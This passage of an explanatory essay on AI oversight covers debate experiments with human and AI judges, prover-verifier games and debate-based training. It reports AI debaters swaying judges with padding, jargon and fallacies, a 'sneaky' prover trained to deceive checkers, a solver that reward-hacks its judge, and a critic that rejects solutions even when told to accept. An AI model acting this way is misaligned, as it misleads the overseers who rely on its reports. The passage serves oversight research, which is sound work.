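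Majority voting seems to be an easy improvement. The researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Having judges discuss the case with one another brought no further improvement.

Across the experiments in which people judged the statement they had just read about, 61 percent of all judgments were right, compared with 74 percent of those made with a confidence rating of 75 or more. An institution could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest, which would be most of the verdicts, to a specialist.

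The questions were factual and required no long chain of reasoning, and the debates were far too short to contain obfuscated arguments. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. The questions are much more like asking whether two pump reports come from one sensor than asking whether a likelihood ratio should be 3 or 4.

### Winning on style

A debate also gives each side a chance to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was the culprit. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose a suspect.

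In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. They padded the arguments, used professional-sounding jargon, kept returning to the opening facts as an anchor, or relied on a logical fallacy. These changes moved judgments toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was significant by itself.

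Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers kept only the rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also reused the opponent's original text, so the opponent never answered the arguments the judge read. A live opponent might have pointed out the padding or the fallacy. But training an AI to win debates also selects for whatever sways judges, so keeping only the persuasive rewrites may be realistic.

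The study had no consultancy group, so it can't show that debate is more vulnerable than consultancy, where a lone adviser could use the same techniques unopposed. It does show that including an opposing argument isn't enough to cancel the techniques' effect.

Few judges detected the rewriting. They reported biased arguing in 55 percent of the rewritten debates and 49 percent of the originals. The 30 percent who correctly named the rewritten side chose it less often than the other judges did (48 percent compared with 63 percent), but they were no better at finding the culprit. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the confidence filter from Carro's experiments.

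The judges' written reasons hint that noticing contradictions may be a defence. Eight judges of rewritten debates based their decision on a contradiction in someone's story, and only two of them sided with the rewritten argument, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are too few to support a conclusion, and all the contradictions came from the easiest of the four stories. If the pattern held up, it would favour probability models, because some contradictions in them are easy to see, such as the mismatched percentages in the benefit claim.

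Speaking order appeared to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

### When the judge is another AI

Institutions will want AI systems to judge some debates, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to a range of older AI systems:

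| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so the debate could add little, while the false side had three turns to mislead them. Some judges gained more when the researchers first instructed them to hold a particular belief about the topic, which was correct in half the cases. With that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50 to 60 percent.

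*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of when an AI judge benefits from debate. In the experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic, but the proposer still defended its own answer, which makes it a better stand-in for an AI adviser than a consultant who has to argue for an assigned answer.

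Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of debater and judge tested, and made no difference in the other two. The gains were between 7 and 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. They came mostly from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

In every successful pairing, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in at least two-thirds of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, that share fell to less than a third, and the judge mostly summarized what each side had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and described the requirement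 as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

An institution could use past cases with known answers to test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It could also keep the procedure short, because the critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the improvement and further rounds of rebuttal rarely changed a verdict. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain, so the benefit apparently came from independent criticism and not just from more text.

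### Training a prover against a verifier

An opponent can also be useful long before any recommendation reaches an overseer. A prover-verifier game uses one in training, to teach an AI system to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran such a game at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large AI system, the prover, writes solutions. A smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round works as follows:

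1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers, and learns to tell them apart.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky.
3. A helpful prover earns the most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns the most for a wrong solution that convinces it.
4. The new solutions, including the sneaky prover's successes, become training material for the verifier in the next round.

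For example, suppose the verifier scores two correct solutions 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.8 and 0.3. The helpful prover gets the highest reward for the correct solution scored 0.9, then for the one scored 0.6, and less for either wrong solution, however convincing it is. The sneaky prover gets the highest reward for the wrong solution scored 0.8, then for the one scored 0.3, and less for either correct solution.

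The sneaky prover is included so that persuasion without substance stops working. If the helpful prover relies on a confident tone, the sneaky prover can copy it, and the verifier learns that tone doesn't indicate correctness. The helpful prover therefore has to find features that wrong solutions can't easily imitate, such as steps that a small verifier can follow and confirm.

The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained it on human judgments. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, so the same training had also produced an AI that was better at deceiving them. The verifier improved because it kept training on the sneaky prover's tricks, and a hurried overseer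 without that training would need the verifier's help.

OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they assessed solutions from AI systems heavily optimized only to get the right answer as when they assessed solutions from less optimized ones. An AI adviser could therefore become harder to oversee as it becomes more accurate.

### The price of being checkable

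The legible prover was less accurate than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 points, from 80 percent of problems correct to 60. An overseer could therefore get recommendations that are easier to check but more often wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the additional errors the overseer catches.

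Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator's versions 56.9 percent. Their own version of the earlier game, in which one AI did both jobs, reached only 22.3 percent. The comparison favors the new method because the single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain much of the loss. They used small, old AI systems and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

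The translator also brings back the problem of detachment. It is trained to reach the solver's answer, which it did 99.8 percent of the time, and to convince the verifier, but not to follow the solver's reasoning. This hardly matters in school mathematics, as with the path through the maze. But if the solver recommended shutting down a pump, the translator would have to find a prior and likelihood ratios that supported the shutdown, whatever had led to the recommendation.

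It would have to do this for bad recommendations too. The solver was wrong about 43 percent of the time, and the translator then argued for a wrong answer, much as the sneaky prover does. The design relies on the verifier to reject those arguments. An overseer without a trained verifier would receive a well-organized argument whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

### Debate as a training signal

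Both versions of the prover-verifier game need an answer key, because the training has to identify the wrong solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained an AI solver on difficult mathematics problems without one. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), rewarding the solver for convincing a weaker AI judge that its answers were right. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

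| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is modest, though it closes 45 percent of the gap to training with the answer key. The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. The solver had learned to earn rewards from the judge through features of the text unrelated to the mathematics, and the most common of these appeared in nearly every solution by 60 percent of the way through training. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held. This stability matters because, without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

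The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this problem in the experiment but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe a concurrent project with a similar design in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

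Late in training, the critic rarely accepted a solution as correct, even when instructed to, because it was rewarded for rejecting solutions. An overseer therefore learns little from the fact that such a critic objected, and has to examine the objection's content.

To find out which judges gain most from debate, Kenton's team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This judge did worst when it saw only the solution, better when it also saw a critique, and better still when the solver could reply. The normal judge gained nothing more from the reply. Elasky and colleagues found that debate fails with judges below a certain level and that rebuttals add little, which seems to conflict with this result. But they measured single verdicts on debaters with no debate training, while Kenton's team measured what a solver learned over a long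 run. A critic may improve training even if the judge is often wrong, as long as the judge's errors don't consistently reward the same bad habits.

In another experiment in the same paper, a legible layout alone did not protect the judge from an AI system that was being trained to win its approval. With no critic, the researchers had the solver set out its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell rapidly. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

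Knowing the right verdict was not enough to persuade the judge, either. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic to argue for the right verdict on each solution. This critic was slow to learn to convince the judge, although one trained only to classify solutions became good at it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei originally hoped that truth would have an advantage in debate, but any advantage in this experiment was small.

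### From mathematics to likelihood ratios

Prover-verifier games and debate training have worked best on problems with a definite answer. Only part of a probability model, such as its calculations, has a definite answer, and calculation errors can be found without a debate.

Opponents look most useful for catching omissions, which other kinds of checking tend to miss. A critic that knows about yesterday's inspection can mention it, and the overseer can look it up in the log. A critic can also point out the shared sensor, which the overseer can confirm from a wiring diagram. The overseer can check either claim in minutes, much as with the quotations in the early debate experiments. However, the critic must have access to the relevant records, and two copies of the same AI system may overlook the same things.

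Input errors are harder to judge. The recommendation to shut down the pump holds only if the likelihood ratio for the wear report is above 2, and the AI adviser puts it at 4. A critic rewarded for rejections will always find a reason to put it at 2 or below. If the plant has records of wear reports on failed and sound pumps, the overseer can ask both sides to justify their figures from those. If the figure rests on judgment, the overseer must choose between two arguments, and the detective stories suggest that length and jargon may affect the choice. Kenton and colleagues similarly say of their own method that, without an objective answer to anchor it, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones. Elasky and colleagues describe the extension to less clear-cut tasks as a hypothesis.

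A plant could train a verifier on past probability models, using records of which pumps failed as a rough answer key. But a pump can keep running even when a warning about it was sound, so the verifier would need many cases. The plant also wouldn't learn whether the pumps it shut down would have failed.

Invented cases with known probabilities avoid this problem. They would also make the sneaky prover useful for testing an institution's engineers. The institution could train one to write probability models that contain a double count, a missing factor or an inflated ratio but still convince a verifier, then mix these with sound models and see which ones the engineers accept. The test would probably be difficult, because the human checkers in Kirchner's study got worse at spotting sneaky solutions as training progressed.
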